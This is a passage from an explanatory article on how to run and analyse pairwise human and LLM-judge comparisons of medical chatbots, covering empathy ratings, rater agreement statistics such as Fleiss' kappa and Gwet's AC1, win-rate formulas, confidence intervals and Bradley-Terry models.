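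| Empathy | 3.36 | 3.00 |
| Engagement (wanting to keep talking) | 2.50 | 3.21 |

The version with empathy instructions kept repeating phrases such as "I understand your feelings", which Chen and colleagues concluded made it seem to follow a template. Patients also wrote longer answers to the version without the instructions, although the psychiatrists who helped design the chatbots had expected empathy to help patients open up. The study had only 14 volunteers, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But researchers comparing only these two versions, and only on empathy, would have picked the one that people were less keen to keep talking to.

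Raters of medical conversations should therefore read all the turns, and researchers could count repeated phrases as a separate check. An LLM judge may miss the repetition. When LLM judges in *HEART* disagreed with human raters, they tended to favour warm replies that had little to do with the conversation.

Sympathy can also be out of place, such as when someone only asks whether to take a tablet with food. If raters must still pick a winner on empathy, they may favor the chatbot that offers sympathy over the one that simply answers the question. The OMNI rubric lets raters mark empathy as "not applicable". It also defines empathy broadly enough to include respectful, nonjudgmental language, so a plain answer can still earn a good rating. In a pairwise comparison, the instructions could tell raters to call the two chatbots equal on empathy when both are polite and the patient has expressed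 no distress.

Reassurance is a more serious case because some definitions count it as part of empathy, and it was one of the features Ruben and colleagues looked for. Chatbot A told the man with the cough that most coughs clear up on their own. That reassurance would probably help it win on empathy, but he needed to see a doctor. Raters shouldn't give credit for comfort that the facts don't support, so they may need to revise their verdict on empathy once they learn about the blood. Whether warmer chatbots are less accurate in general is a separate question.

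### Is "empathy" the right word?

Critics object to the word "empathy" because a chatbot has no feelings to share and no concern for the patient. The psychologist Anat Perry titled a 2023 article *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy*. The Topol Review, a 2019 report on technology for Britain's National Health Service, also described empathy and compassion as human skills that AI cannot replicate.

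The objection is stronger for some meanings of empathy than for others. Festor and colleagues distinguish recognising what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and wanting to help. A chatbot can produce text that correctly identifies a patient's fear, but critics would deny that it shares the fear or wants to help. Rubin's experiment also suggests that people care whether a reply comes from a person or an AI. Participants were willing to wait longer for a person's reply when they could have had an AI's immediately.

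Others, including the psychologists Paul Bloom and Michael Inzlicht, argue that simulated empathy can be valuable in its own right. People tire and care more about those close to them, while a chatbot can respond patiently to anyone at any hour, including people who have nobody else to ask. *HEART* defines empathy through observable behaviour, such as validating an emotion or adjusting to a change of mood, which avoids the question of whether a chatbot has feelings.

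In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Jeremy Howick (2025), one of the reviewers of the 15 studies, partly blames medicine for the chatbots' lead, arguing that "we've turned doctors into robots". That may be partly true, but short forum posts by volunteers are poor evidence for it. His article also describes the rating tools as validated, but only one of the studies used a validated tool.

Ratings can't settle the dispute, because raters judge the wording and can't see what lies behind it. A physician who writes two brisk lines to a stranger may care a great deal. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, participants rated how far an author seemed to have "similar emotions or situations" to the person asking for advice. Even when labelled as AI, GPT-4's advice averaged 3.23 out of 5, almost the same as the human advice (3.31). Few participants can have believed that GPT-4 had experienced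 a break-up, so they were probably judging how the advice sounded.

It seems reasonable to keep using "empathy" for a criterion that raters and readers already understand, provided that researchers make clear who judged it and from what. When chatbot A wins a comparison, "readers found A's wording more empathetic" accurately describes the result. Writing "A is more empathetic" instead can lead people to assume that patients felt better cared for, which the patients themselves might well dispute.

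## Choosing raters and measuring their agreement

One rater judged all four criteria in the cough example. Another rater might have given different verdicts, so researchers have to decide who should judge each criterion, how many raters to use and what to do when raters disagree.

Patients are the best judges of whether a chatbot's wording is clear and makes them feel supported. Lay raters are a reasonable substitute for judging clarity, because most of them don't know medical terms either. They are a weaker substitute for judging whether patients would feel supported, since they aren't ill or worried. Clinicians should judge how well the chatbot asks questions and whether it is accurate and safe.

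The safety of an answer often depends on what the chatbot leaves out. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians assessed chatbots' answers. One example of a bad answer tells an alcoholic how to quit drinking but doesn't mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. Another explains how to manage a child's fever but doesn't say that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care. Most lay raters would probably not notice either omission.

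Clinicians can also recognise when an omission doesn't matter. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE talked to real patients, and in 43 of 98 cases clinicians considered it acceptable that AMIE had not asked about family history. But only patients can say whether they trust a chatbot. On the criteria that both groups judged, patients tended to rate the conversations less favourably than clinicians did. Patients were also more often neutral about AMIE's honesty and its handling of confidential information than about its other qualities.

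It is harder to decide who should rate empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had communication experts and crowdworkers (lay people doing small online tasks) rate 200 conversations in which one person supported another. The experts were better at noticing dismissive replies, such as "Yea, we all wish things were different". In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. But in one set of conversations, the people seeking support had also given ratings, and the crowdworkers matched them better than the experts did on six of nine questions. The median agreement with the support seekers, corrected for chance, was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowdworkers and support seekers may have agreed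 more only because both rated generously. Even so, experts don't seem to be a good substitute for the person who needed the support.

### Cancer patients and oncologists disagree

In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared oncologists' and patients' ratings of the same replies. They collected 4,257 written exchanges between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. In 2,364 exchanges the patient wanted an explanation, for example of a symptom or a scan, and in the other 1,893 the patient wanted help with a decision, such as which treatment to choose. A panel of three oncologists and another of 20 cancer patients rated the empathy of both sets of replies on a five-point scale from "poor" to "excellent".

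| Share of replies rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists, on explanations | 6.4% | 76.2% |
| Patients, on explanations | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| Oncologists, on decisions | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Patients, on decisions | 70.3% | 16.9% |

In both scenarios, the oncologists found GPT-4 more empathetic, while the patients found the physicians more empathetic. The patients' preference was slight for explanations, because GPT-4 also received fewer of the two lowest ratings (7.7% against 16.3%), but very large for decisions.

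The patients also rated only 51% of GPT-4's replies on decisions at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the physicians'. But the oncologists judged 97% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of the physicians' fully accurate, so patients' trust was a poor guide to accuracy.

Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's long replies, with their comforting words and lifestyle advice, seemed caring to oncologists but made it hard for patients to find the main point. Patients may also have recognised the chatbot's style, since the researchers removed only its disclaimers and advice to see a professional. Recognition alone doesn't explain the result well, because it should also have lowered patients' ratings of GPT-4's explanations, and they rated the two sources almost equally on those.

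The study used rating scales instead of pairwise comparison, and the patients judged replies to other people's messages. The panels were small, however many replies they rated. Even so, the disagreement on decisions is too large to ignore, and an empathy win rate from clinicians clearly can't replace one from patients. Doctor-R1's results also differed between lay raters and physicians, which is another reason to report each group separately.

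### Running the comparison

Researchers should hide the source of each conversation, and the people who judge the conversations should not be the ones who collected them. Researchers should also randomise which conversation appears on the left, so that a habit of preferring the first one doesn't favour either chatbot. With a small number of pairs, it is better to put each chatbot on the left exactly half the time. *ChatThero* (2025), a study of a chatbot for addiction recovery, had two physicians compare replies without knowing which model wrote them, with the order randomised and balanced.

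Raters should be able to record a tie. Otherwise they have to guess when they see no difference, and the guesses make them look less consistent than they are. The instructions should explain whether a tie means the conversations are equally good or the rater can't tell which is better. A clinician who doesn't know enough about skin disease to compare two consultations needs a separate "cannot judge" option.

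Before the study begins, raters should practise on sample pairs that won't count towards the results. They can discuss their disagreements and ask about unclear instructions. Clinicians might agree, for example, that a missed danger sign outweighs a repeated question. Patients who judge how supportive a conversation feels need the task explained, but they shouldn't be taught what to feel. Even after an hour of training, one group of crowdworkers in the study by Kumar and colleagues was less reliable than the experts.

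At least three people should judge each pair independently. They can discuss it afterwards, but the researchers should keep the original verdicts. In the cancer study, two oncologists made the medical ratings separately, then settled their differences in a discussion with a third. This is a sensible way to reach a final verdict, but that verdict alone doesn't show how often the first two disagreed.

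A sentence of explanation with each verdict is worth the extra time, because it can expose a halo effect.

Researchers should report how they recruited and paid raters and what the raters consented to. In the cancer study, 20 of the 76 patients invited took part as unpaid volunteers. Each rated more than 400 exchanges, about a tenth of the total. Patients willing to do that much unpaid work may not be typical, and they may have read the last hundred exchanges less carefully than the first hundred.

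### Raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict. With three raters, each case has three pairs. If all three choose A, every pair agrees and the case scores 100%. If two choose A and one chooses B, only one pair agrees and the case scores 33%. Raw agreement is the average score over all cases.

Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for that:

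kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers estimate chance agreement by squaring the proportion of verdicts in each category and adding the squares. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

In this invented example, three raters judge ten cases on two criteria. They have to pick a winner, which keeps the arithmetic short. Allowing ties would only add a third possible verdict.

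| | Questioning skill | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where all three choose A | 3 | 6 |
| Cases with two for A, one for B | 2 | 4 |
| Cases with one for A, two for B | 2 | 0 |
| Cases where all three choose B | 3 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 73% | 73% |
| A's share of the 30 verdicts | 50% | 87% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 50% | 77% |
| **Fleiss' kappa** | **0.47** | **−0.15** |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 50% | 23% |
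| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.47** | **0.65** |

The raters agree 73% of the time on both criteria, but kappa is moderate for questioning skill and negative for empathy. Since 87% of the empathy verdicts favour A, raters would be expected to agree 77% of the time by chance (0.87² + 0.13²), slightly more often than they did. When nearly everyone prefers the same chatbot, a few dissenting verdicts are enough to bring kappa down to zero despite high agreement, which statisticians call the kappa paradox.

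Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Researchers multiply each verdict's share by the combined share of all the other verdicts, add up the results, and divide by one less than the number of possible verdicts. For empathy, the estimate is 23% and AC1 is 0.65. This estimate gets smaller as the verdicts become more lopsided, whereas the one in kappa gets larger.

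In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) found the paradox in real data. Three evaluators noted whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities, and nearly all had randomised individuals. Raw agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88.

Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be appropriate, but this seems too strong. If two raters each choose A 90% of the time without reading the conversations, they agree on 82% of cases and AC1 is 0.78, which is fairly high. Kappa is 0, which describes their agreement better because it arises only by chance. When raters choose A in most cases, a low kappa can therefore mean either that A is better in almost all of them or that the raters habitually choose A. Adding a few pairs in which B is obviously better would help to distinguish these explanations.

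It makes sense to report raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and the number of verdicts for each chatbot. Labels such as "substantial", which many papers attach to kappas between 0.61 and 0.80, warrant caution. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the labels they proposed were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the labels don't apply to AC1.

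### Three patients and three physicians

An early comparison with real patients, *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024), had a kappa of −0.15, the same as in the invented empathy example. Three men who had had surgery for prostate cancer read replies to 70 questions from other prostate-cancer patients. A Mayo Clinic physician wrote one reply to each question, and ChatGPT, instructed to be empathetic and stay within 100 words, wrote the other. The replies were in random order, and the men didn't know which was which. By majority vote, they judged ChatGPT's reply more empathetic on 51 of the 70 questions (72.85%).

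Lopsided verdicts can't explain the low kappa here. If all three men judged every question and had to pick a winner, as the percentages suggest, the published figures imply that ChatGPT got between 53% and 65% of the individual votes. The men would have been unanimous on only 10 to 15 questions, fewer than the roughly 17 or 18 expected if they had tossed coins. AC1 would also have been close to zero or below it.

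The men leaned towards ChatGPT overall, since 51 out of 70 is unlikely to be luck. But they hardly agreed on which of its replies were better, and most of its wins must have been by two votes to one, which a win rate based on majority votes counts the same as unanimous wins. It would be fair to say that two of three patients usually preferred ChatGPT's reply, but not that patients agreed it was more empathetic.

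*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) tested whether a simulated patient seems more realistic when it describes its symptoms vaguely. Three physicians read 41 conversations, each with two versions of the patient's last reply, and chose the one more like a real patient or called a tie, without knowing which simulator had produced which reply. The vaguer version won 46.3% of cases, the original won 24.4%, and neither won the rest. Agreement among the physicians was close to chance, with a kappa of −0.06 and an AC1 of 0.06.

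The physicians really did disagree, although Won and colleagues partly blame the kappa paradox for the low kappa. Each pair of physicians gave the same verdict in only 29 to 42% of cases, and random choices among three options would match in about 33%. The paper also reports that at least two of the three agreed in 70% of cases, but random choices would produce such a majority in 78%.

One physician, a specialist in digestive diseases, rated the two versions comparable in 22 of the 41 cases, mostly those outside that speciality. On the other 19, AC1 rose to 0.48. The researchers conclude that the physicians were unsure outside their own fields and didn't really disagree about realism. This is plausible for the specialist, who preferred the vaguer version in 18 of the 19. But the other two physicians agreed in 42.1% of those 19 cases, almost the same as in the full set (41.5%). AC1 rose because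 the specialist's ties were left out, so the increase is weak evidence that the three shared a view.

The kappa paradox applies to the 19 cases, where about three-quarters of the verdicts favoured the vaguer version. Raw agreement averaged 58%, but kappa would have been slightly negative. AC1 is more informative than kappa for those cases, but selecting the cases after seeing the verdicts makes AC1 hard to interpret.

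### Noise or a difference in taste

Disagreement between raters can be noise, where a rater's own verdict changes from day to day, or a difference in taste, where each rater's verdict stays the same. The easiest way to tell is to show each rater some of the pairs again about a week later, with the sides swapped. If a rater repeats her own verdicts 90% of the time but matches a colleague only 55% of the time, they probably have different tastes. If she repeats her own only 55% of the time, she may be guessing.

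Neither study with three raters published repeat verdicts, so we can't tell whether the raters had different preferences or were just inconsistent. In the prostate-cancer study, one man may have liked warmth and another a direct answer, or all three may have found many of the replies too similar to tell apart. The split between oncologists and patients over GPT-4 is much more likely to be real, because it went the same way in both scenarios and was very large in one.

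Agreement can also be low because the conversations being rated are similar in quality. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of annotators scored 12 practice consultations for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and their agreement was close to zero on all three. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of language quality, but if all 12 consultations were about equally fluent, the differences between their scores would be mostly noise, however good the annotators were.

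Vague criteria lower agreement further. Among Kumar's experts, median agreement was about 0.7 on whether a supporter had asked questions and encouraged the other person to say more, but only 0.28 on fluency. Raters can see questions in the text, but answering "Did the language seem accurate?" requires a good deal of judgment.

More raters and clearer definitions reduce noise, but they don't remove differences in taste. If half the patients want comfort and half want a quick answer, a 50% win rate describes neither group, so researchers should report the two separately. When clinicians disagree about safety, researchers should review the case again rather than rely on a majority vote, because one clinician in three may have noticed that the chatbot missed a danger sign.

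### Using a language model as the judge

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge and check its judgments against human ones on a sample. Gong and colleagues did this for MAQuE by having seven lay raters compare 208 conversations from four models, choosing left, tie or right on each criterion. The correlation between the raters' choices and GPT-4o mini's scores was 0.66 for clarity, 0.85 for coherence, 0.92 for adherence to the doctor's role and 0.99 for empathy.

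The meaning of the almost perfect figure for empathy depends on how the researchers calculated it. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) explains the two usual methods. A system-level correlation compares the models' average scores, while a sample-level correlation compares different models' scores on the same case and then averages over the cases. The MAQuE paper doesn't state which it used. If the correlation was system-level, it is based on only four points, one for each model.

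One of the four models, UltraMedical, also scored far higher on empathy than the others in MAQuE's main comparison. The table shows the judge's scores from that comparison next to invented human scores that reverse the order of the other three models.

| Model | LLM judge's empathy score | Invented human score |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.434 | 0.544 |
| GPT-5 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.544 | 0.434 |
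| UltraMedical | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The correlation is 0.90 across all four models but −0.81 without UltraMedical, because the judge and the humans completely disagree about the order of the other three. A high correlation across very different chatbots shows that the judge can spot a large difference, but not that it can choose between two good chatbots, which is usually why people run a comparison. The four models' clarity scores were much closer together, from 0.590 to 0.751, which may be why the correlation was lowest for clarity.

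Machine translation researchers have also faced this problem. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examined BLEU, an automatic score for translations. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the researchers removed the outlying translation systems.

LLM judges can still be useful. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (medians of 0.60 and 0.58). The French study found strong agreement between GPT-4o mini and humans on checklists for the simpler practice consultations, but not on fluency or naturalness. An LLM judge is probably safest when given a list of facts to check, such as whether the chatbot asked about blood.

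A language model is less safe as a substitute for patients. The prostate-cancer study also had LLaMA, an open model that is weak by current standards, pick the more empathetic replies. It chose ChatGPT's in 79 to 92% of cases, depending on the instructions, so it agreed with the patients on the overall winner. But most of the published correlations between its choices and the patients' verdicts were only between 0.13 and 0.26. They were low partly because the patients' majority vote was so unstable that no judge could have matched it closely.

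In one case, a man had priapism, a prolonged and potentially harmful erection. The physician told him to stop taking his sleeping medicine, trazodone, because it could be contributing. ChatGPT discussed his sleep problems and promised to work with him on a solution. The patients found the physician more empathetic, but LLaMA chose ChatGPT every time, once praising it for offering hope.

An LLM judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans researchers compare it with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. LLM judges can also favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing, according to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026). Favouring its own writing is a particular problem when the judge is also one of the chatbots being compared.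 *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this could distort the comparison even when overall agreement with humans looks high.

Researchers can deal with position bias by running every comparison in both orders, and with self-preference by using a judge from a different company. They should also check the judge separately on each criterion, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends. It cites a study in which the best of five LLM judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped only a little. The human-rated sample for this check should include plenty of pairs from the chatbots the researchers want to compare, especially if those chatbots are close in quality.

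## Calculating a win rate

In the cough example, a rater judged twenty pairs of conversations on fluency. Chatbot A won 5, lost 4 and tied 11. Its win rate is 56% if the researchers drop the ties, 25% if they divide its wins by all twenty pairs, and 52.5% if they count each tie as half a win. Researchers use all three methods and call each result a win rate.

### Three formulas

If W is the number of wins, L the losses, T the ties and N the total, the three rates are:

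| Rate | Formula | Question it answers | Score if the chatbots are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive rate | W / (W + L) | When raters have a preference, how often is it for this chatbot? | 50% |
| Outright rate | W / N | How often do raters prefer this chatbot? | Below 50% if there are any ties |
| Split-tie rate | (W + T/2) / N | How often would this chatbot win if a coin toss settled every tie? | 50% |

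Compton and colleagues published enough counts to calculate all three for MEDCOD, their history-taking chatbot. They compared the full system with a version that had learned a single expert-written wording for each question. Five medical professionals each worked through 18 of 30 common complaints. For each complaint, they chose a diagnosis, played a patient who had it, and chatted with both systems at once, giving both the same answers without knowing which was which. After ten questions, or sooner if the conversation reached a diagnosis, they judged which system a new patient would prefer. Three people covered each complaint, which produced 90 judgments.

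| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Decisive rate | Outright rate | Split-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | 49 | 16 | 25 | 75.4% | 54.4% | 68.3% |
| Majority vote on each complaint | 20 | 2 | 8 | 90.9% | 66.7% | 80.0% |

Ties can make a large lead look narrow when only one system's outright rate is given. Here one system's rate was 54.4% and the other's was 17.8%. With the remaining 27.8% tied, two equal systems would each have scored about 36%. Reports should therefore give both systems' outright rates.

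### What a tie can mean

MEDCOD's judges could record a tie by giving both systems a point or by giving neither a point. The full system received 63 points and its rival 30, each 14 more than its number of outright wins, so the judges must have considered both systems good in 14 of the ties and both bad in the other 11. None of the three formulas distinguishes these two kinds of tie. *CoArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that operate computers, counts "both unacceptable" as a tie in its ratings but also records it separately.

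Some criteria produce far more ties than others. In the English part of *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual collection of human preferences for testing LLM judges, people called 96% of pairs equal on safety but only 14% equal on overall quality. In 100 such pairs, only about four judgments would count toward the decisive rate for safety. If three of those four favored one model, its decisive rate would be 75%, its outright rate 3% and its split-tie rate 51%.

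Researchers disagree about whether a tie means that two chatbots are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Between 30 and 40% of the votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions, but had little to do with how close the models' ratings were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) also used Chatbot Arena data, but found that closely matched models tied more often, with a median tie rate of 21% against 11% overall. The findings may differ partly because Lee compared a few dozen heavily tested pairs of models, while Tang and colleagues analysed individual votes.

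If easy cases cause many ties, the choice of cases affects the win rate. Two chatbots may give equally good advice about an ordinary cold even if only one would recognise the danger of a bloody cough. Adding more colds to the test moves the split-tie rate towards 50% but may leave the decisive rate unchanged. However, the decisive rate can make a handful of preferences look like a large advantage. Neither rate is always better, so it is safest to publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties and let readers calculate what they need.

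### Why majority voting widens the margin

Majority voting replaces the three judgments on each complaint with one. It raised MEDCOD's decisive rate from 75.4% to 90.9% on the same set of judgments, because it discards minority votes. If a chatbot wins each of ten cases by two votes to one, its win rate is 67% counted by individual votes and 100% counted by majority vote.

A majority-vote win rate depends on the number of raters as well as on the chatbots. If each rater independently prefers a chatbot with probability p, and there are no ties, a majority of three prefers it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 65% when p is 60%, and 84% when p is 75%. With 101 raters, it would be about 98% when p is 60%.

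MEDCOD's judges could also call a tie, which changes the calculation slightly. If all 90 judgments had been independent, with the same overall shares of wins, losses and ties, voting would have raised the decisive rate to about 87%, so most of the increase follows from the arithmetic of voting.

Majority voting makes sense when a question has a right answer that a rater might miss by accident, such as whether the chatbot asked about blood. It is less suitable for judging empathy, because a patient reads the conversation alone and may well agree with the minority. The three prostate-cancer patients, for example, probably split two to one on most questions. A report that uses majority votes should also include the individual judgments.

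### Adding an interval

MEDCOD's decisive rate comes from 65 judgments, and another 65 would probably have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if they repeated the study many times. The Wilson interval works well for a decisive rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

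Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of decisive judgments and z is 1.96. For 49 wins out of 65, the interval runs from about 64% to 84%, if the judgments are independent.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer here but fails in small samples. For the 20 wins out of 22 after majority voting, it gives an impossible range of 79% to 103%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 97%. If a chatbot won all ten of its comparisons, the familiar formula would give 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval would start at 72%.

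Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with a known true rate. Even with 100 data points, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative.

The split-tie rate needs a different interval calculation because each comparison can score 1, ½ or 0. Treating the rate as an ordinary average gives MEDCOD an interval of about 60% to 76%.

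### Shared cases and shared raters

MEDCOD's 90 judgments weren't independent. Three people judged each complaint, and some complaints may have suited one system better. Each person also gave 18 judgments, so someone who disliked a chatbot that kept thanking them could have affected a fifth of the results.

The design effect measures how much this matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives it as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average number of judgments in a group. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is 0 if judgments in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgments.

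If the ICC within complaints were 0.3, three judgments per complaint would give a design effect of 1.6, and the 90 judgments would be worth about 56 independent judgments. If the ICC within raters were only 0.1, the design effect would be 2.7 because each rater gave 18 judgments, and the 90 would be worth about 33. At that ICC, one rater's judgments could never be worth more than ten independent ones, however many pairs she read. Recruiting more raters is therefore often better than giving the same raters more work. Lee found almost no clustering effect within questions in Chatbot Arena, but nearly every vote there concerned a different question.

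One remedy is a form of bootstrap that resamples whole cases. For MEDCOD, a program would draw 30 complaints at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keep all three judgments on each. It would then calculate the win rate, repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The correction can be small or very large, so researchers can't safely guess its size. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by their research proposals, resampled groups of six related comparisons and got intervals 11 to 27% wider than when it resampled single comparisons. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategy games, resampling whole groups of trials made the intervals a median of 4.1 times wider than Wilson intervals.

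Resampling complaints doesn't deal with shared raters, though, and five raters are too few to resample reliably. A mixed model can handle cases and raters together. It estimates an overall preference for one chatbot, plus an adjustment for each case and each rater:

log-odds that A wins = overall preference + case adjustment + rater adjustment

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Large estimated differences between raters widen the model's interval for the overall preference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed model as a generalisation of the usual corrections for grouped data.

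Even a mixed model can't estimate precisely how much raters vary when there are only five. With so few, it helps to publish each rater's win rate and to check whether the result holds when any one rater is left out.

MEDCOD would probably still have led if the researchers had chosen other complaints. If the two systems had been equal, a split as uneven as 20 to 2 would occur in only about one study in 8,000. But the same five people judged everything, so it is less certain that other clinicians would agree, let alone patients.

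### How many comparisons are enough

Before a study starts, researchers should work out how many comparisons they need. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Lee gives an approximate formula for the number of decisive judgments. At 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, it is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / 4d²

Here d is the distance between the true decisive rate and 50%. If that rate is 60%, d is 0.1, and telling it from 50% requires an n of about 196. A slightly more exact formula gives 194.

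| True decisive rate | Decisive judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 785 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 65% | about 87 |
| 70% | about 49 |
| 75% | about 31 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many judgments. These figures leave out ties and assume that judgments are independent. If 28% of pairs end in a tie, as in MEDCOD, researchers need about 270 pairs to get 194 decisive judgments. They then need to multiply the 270 by the design effect to account for dependence between judgments.

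The twenty cases in the invented study are far too few to estimate the win rate precisely. Chatbot A won 13 and lost 5 on empathy, a decisive rate of 72%. The Wilson interval runs from 49% to 88%, so the chatbots might be equally empathetic, or A might be far ahead.

Lee stresses that such a result isn't evidence that the chatbots are equal. To argue that they are, researchers would need a narrow interval around 50%. An interval from 45% to 55% requires about 385 independent decisive judgments, even if they split exactly in half.

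The smallest difference that would change somebody's decision is a better basis for planning the number of judgments than a difference estimated from a pilot study. A hospital that would switch chatbots for a 60% win rate but not for 52% can plan for 60%. Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In one worked example, a chatbot wins 56% of 50 judgments, and the formula gives 731 judgments for the main study at 90% power. But the Wilson interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 69%, so the right number could be much smaller or larger. The pilot is still useful for estimating how many pairs will tie.

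### Results against several opponents

Researchers often pool results against several opponents into a single win rate, as Lai and colleagues did after excluding ties. That rate depends on which opponents were included.

Suppose chatbot E wins 40 of 100 decisive comparisons against a strong rival and 90 of 100 against an old model. Its pooled win rate is 65%. If the researchers add two more old models and E wins 90 of 100 against each, the rate rises to 310 out of 400, or 77.5%, although E hasn't improved. Chatbot F was compared only with the strong rival and won 55 of 100. F has a much lower pooled rate than E but did better against the strong rival.

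Win rates are fairer when raters compare every pair of chatbots on the same cases. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents, uses this design and divides each agent's wins by (K − 1) × N, where K is the number of agents and N is the number of tasks, so each opponent has equal weight. The rates still depend on which agents are included, so they can't be compared with rates from another study.

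The Bradley-Terry model takes the strength of the opponents into account. It gives each chatbot a positive number, s, for its strength:

chance that E beats F = s(E) / (s(E) + s(F))

Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Only their ratios matter, so we can set the strong rival's strength to 1. Chatbot E won 40 comparisons and lost 60 against that rival, which gives E a strength of 0.67. F won 55 and lost 45 against the same rival, which gives F a strength of 1.22. The model predicts that F would beat E in 65% of comparisons (1.22 / (1.22 + 0.67)), even though no one has compared them directly.

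This prediction assumes that each chatbot has a single strength for all cases and raters. If F is excellent on coughs and poor on rashes, its strength will depend on how many of each the test contains. Like the Wilson interval, the standard calculation treats judgments as independent.

The basic model doesn't account for ties either. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two solutions. One counts a tie as half a win for each side, and the other adds a parameter that controls how often ties occur. In the Rao-Kupper version of the second, a rater calls a tie when the difference between the chatbots falls below a threshold. According to *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025), Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when many comparisons were draws and needed many observations to stabilize. The model is therefore a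 poor choice for criteria such as fluency, where good chatbots often tie.

Circular preferences are a more basic problem. Suppose a third of raters care most about kindness and rank three chatbots E, F, G from best to worst. Another third care most about good questions and rank them F, G, E. The rest want clear advice and rank them G, E, F. Then E beats F, F beats G, and G beats E, each in two-thirds of comparisons.

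All three chatbots have the same overall record, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Each prediction is off by 17 percentage points. More data wouldn't help, because no set of strengths can represent a cycle in which each chatbot beats one of the others and loses to the other. A table of results for each pair would show the problem, and so would separate results for each group of raters.

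Many pairs of models in Chatbot Arena are never compared directly, so it needs a method like Bradley-Terry. Most medical studies compare only a few chatbots, so they can report the result for each pair.

### Testing many criteria

The more criteria researchers test, the more likely they are to find a difference by luck. If two chatbots are equal on four independent criteria, and the researchers accept a 5% chance of a false positive on each, they have a 19% chance of getting at least one. With four criteria and six opponents, there are 24 tests and the chance is 71%. The chance is lower if the criteria are correlated, as they are when there is a halo effect, but still well above 5%.

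Holm's correction keeps the chance of getting any false positives across all the criteria at 5% or less. Researchers rank the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the chatbots were equal. With four criteria, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on. Once a p-value misses its threshold, that result and all those after it are treated as not statistically significant.

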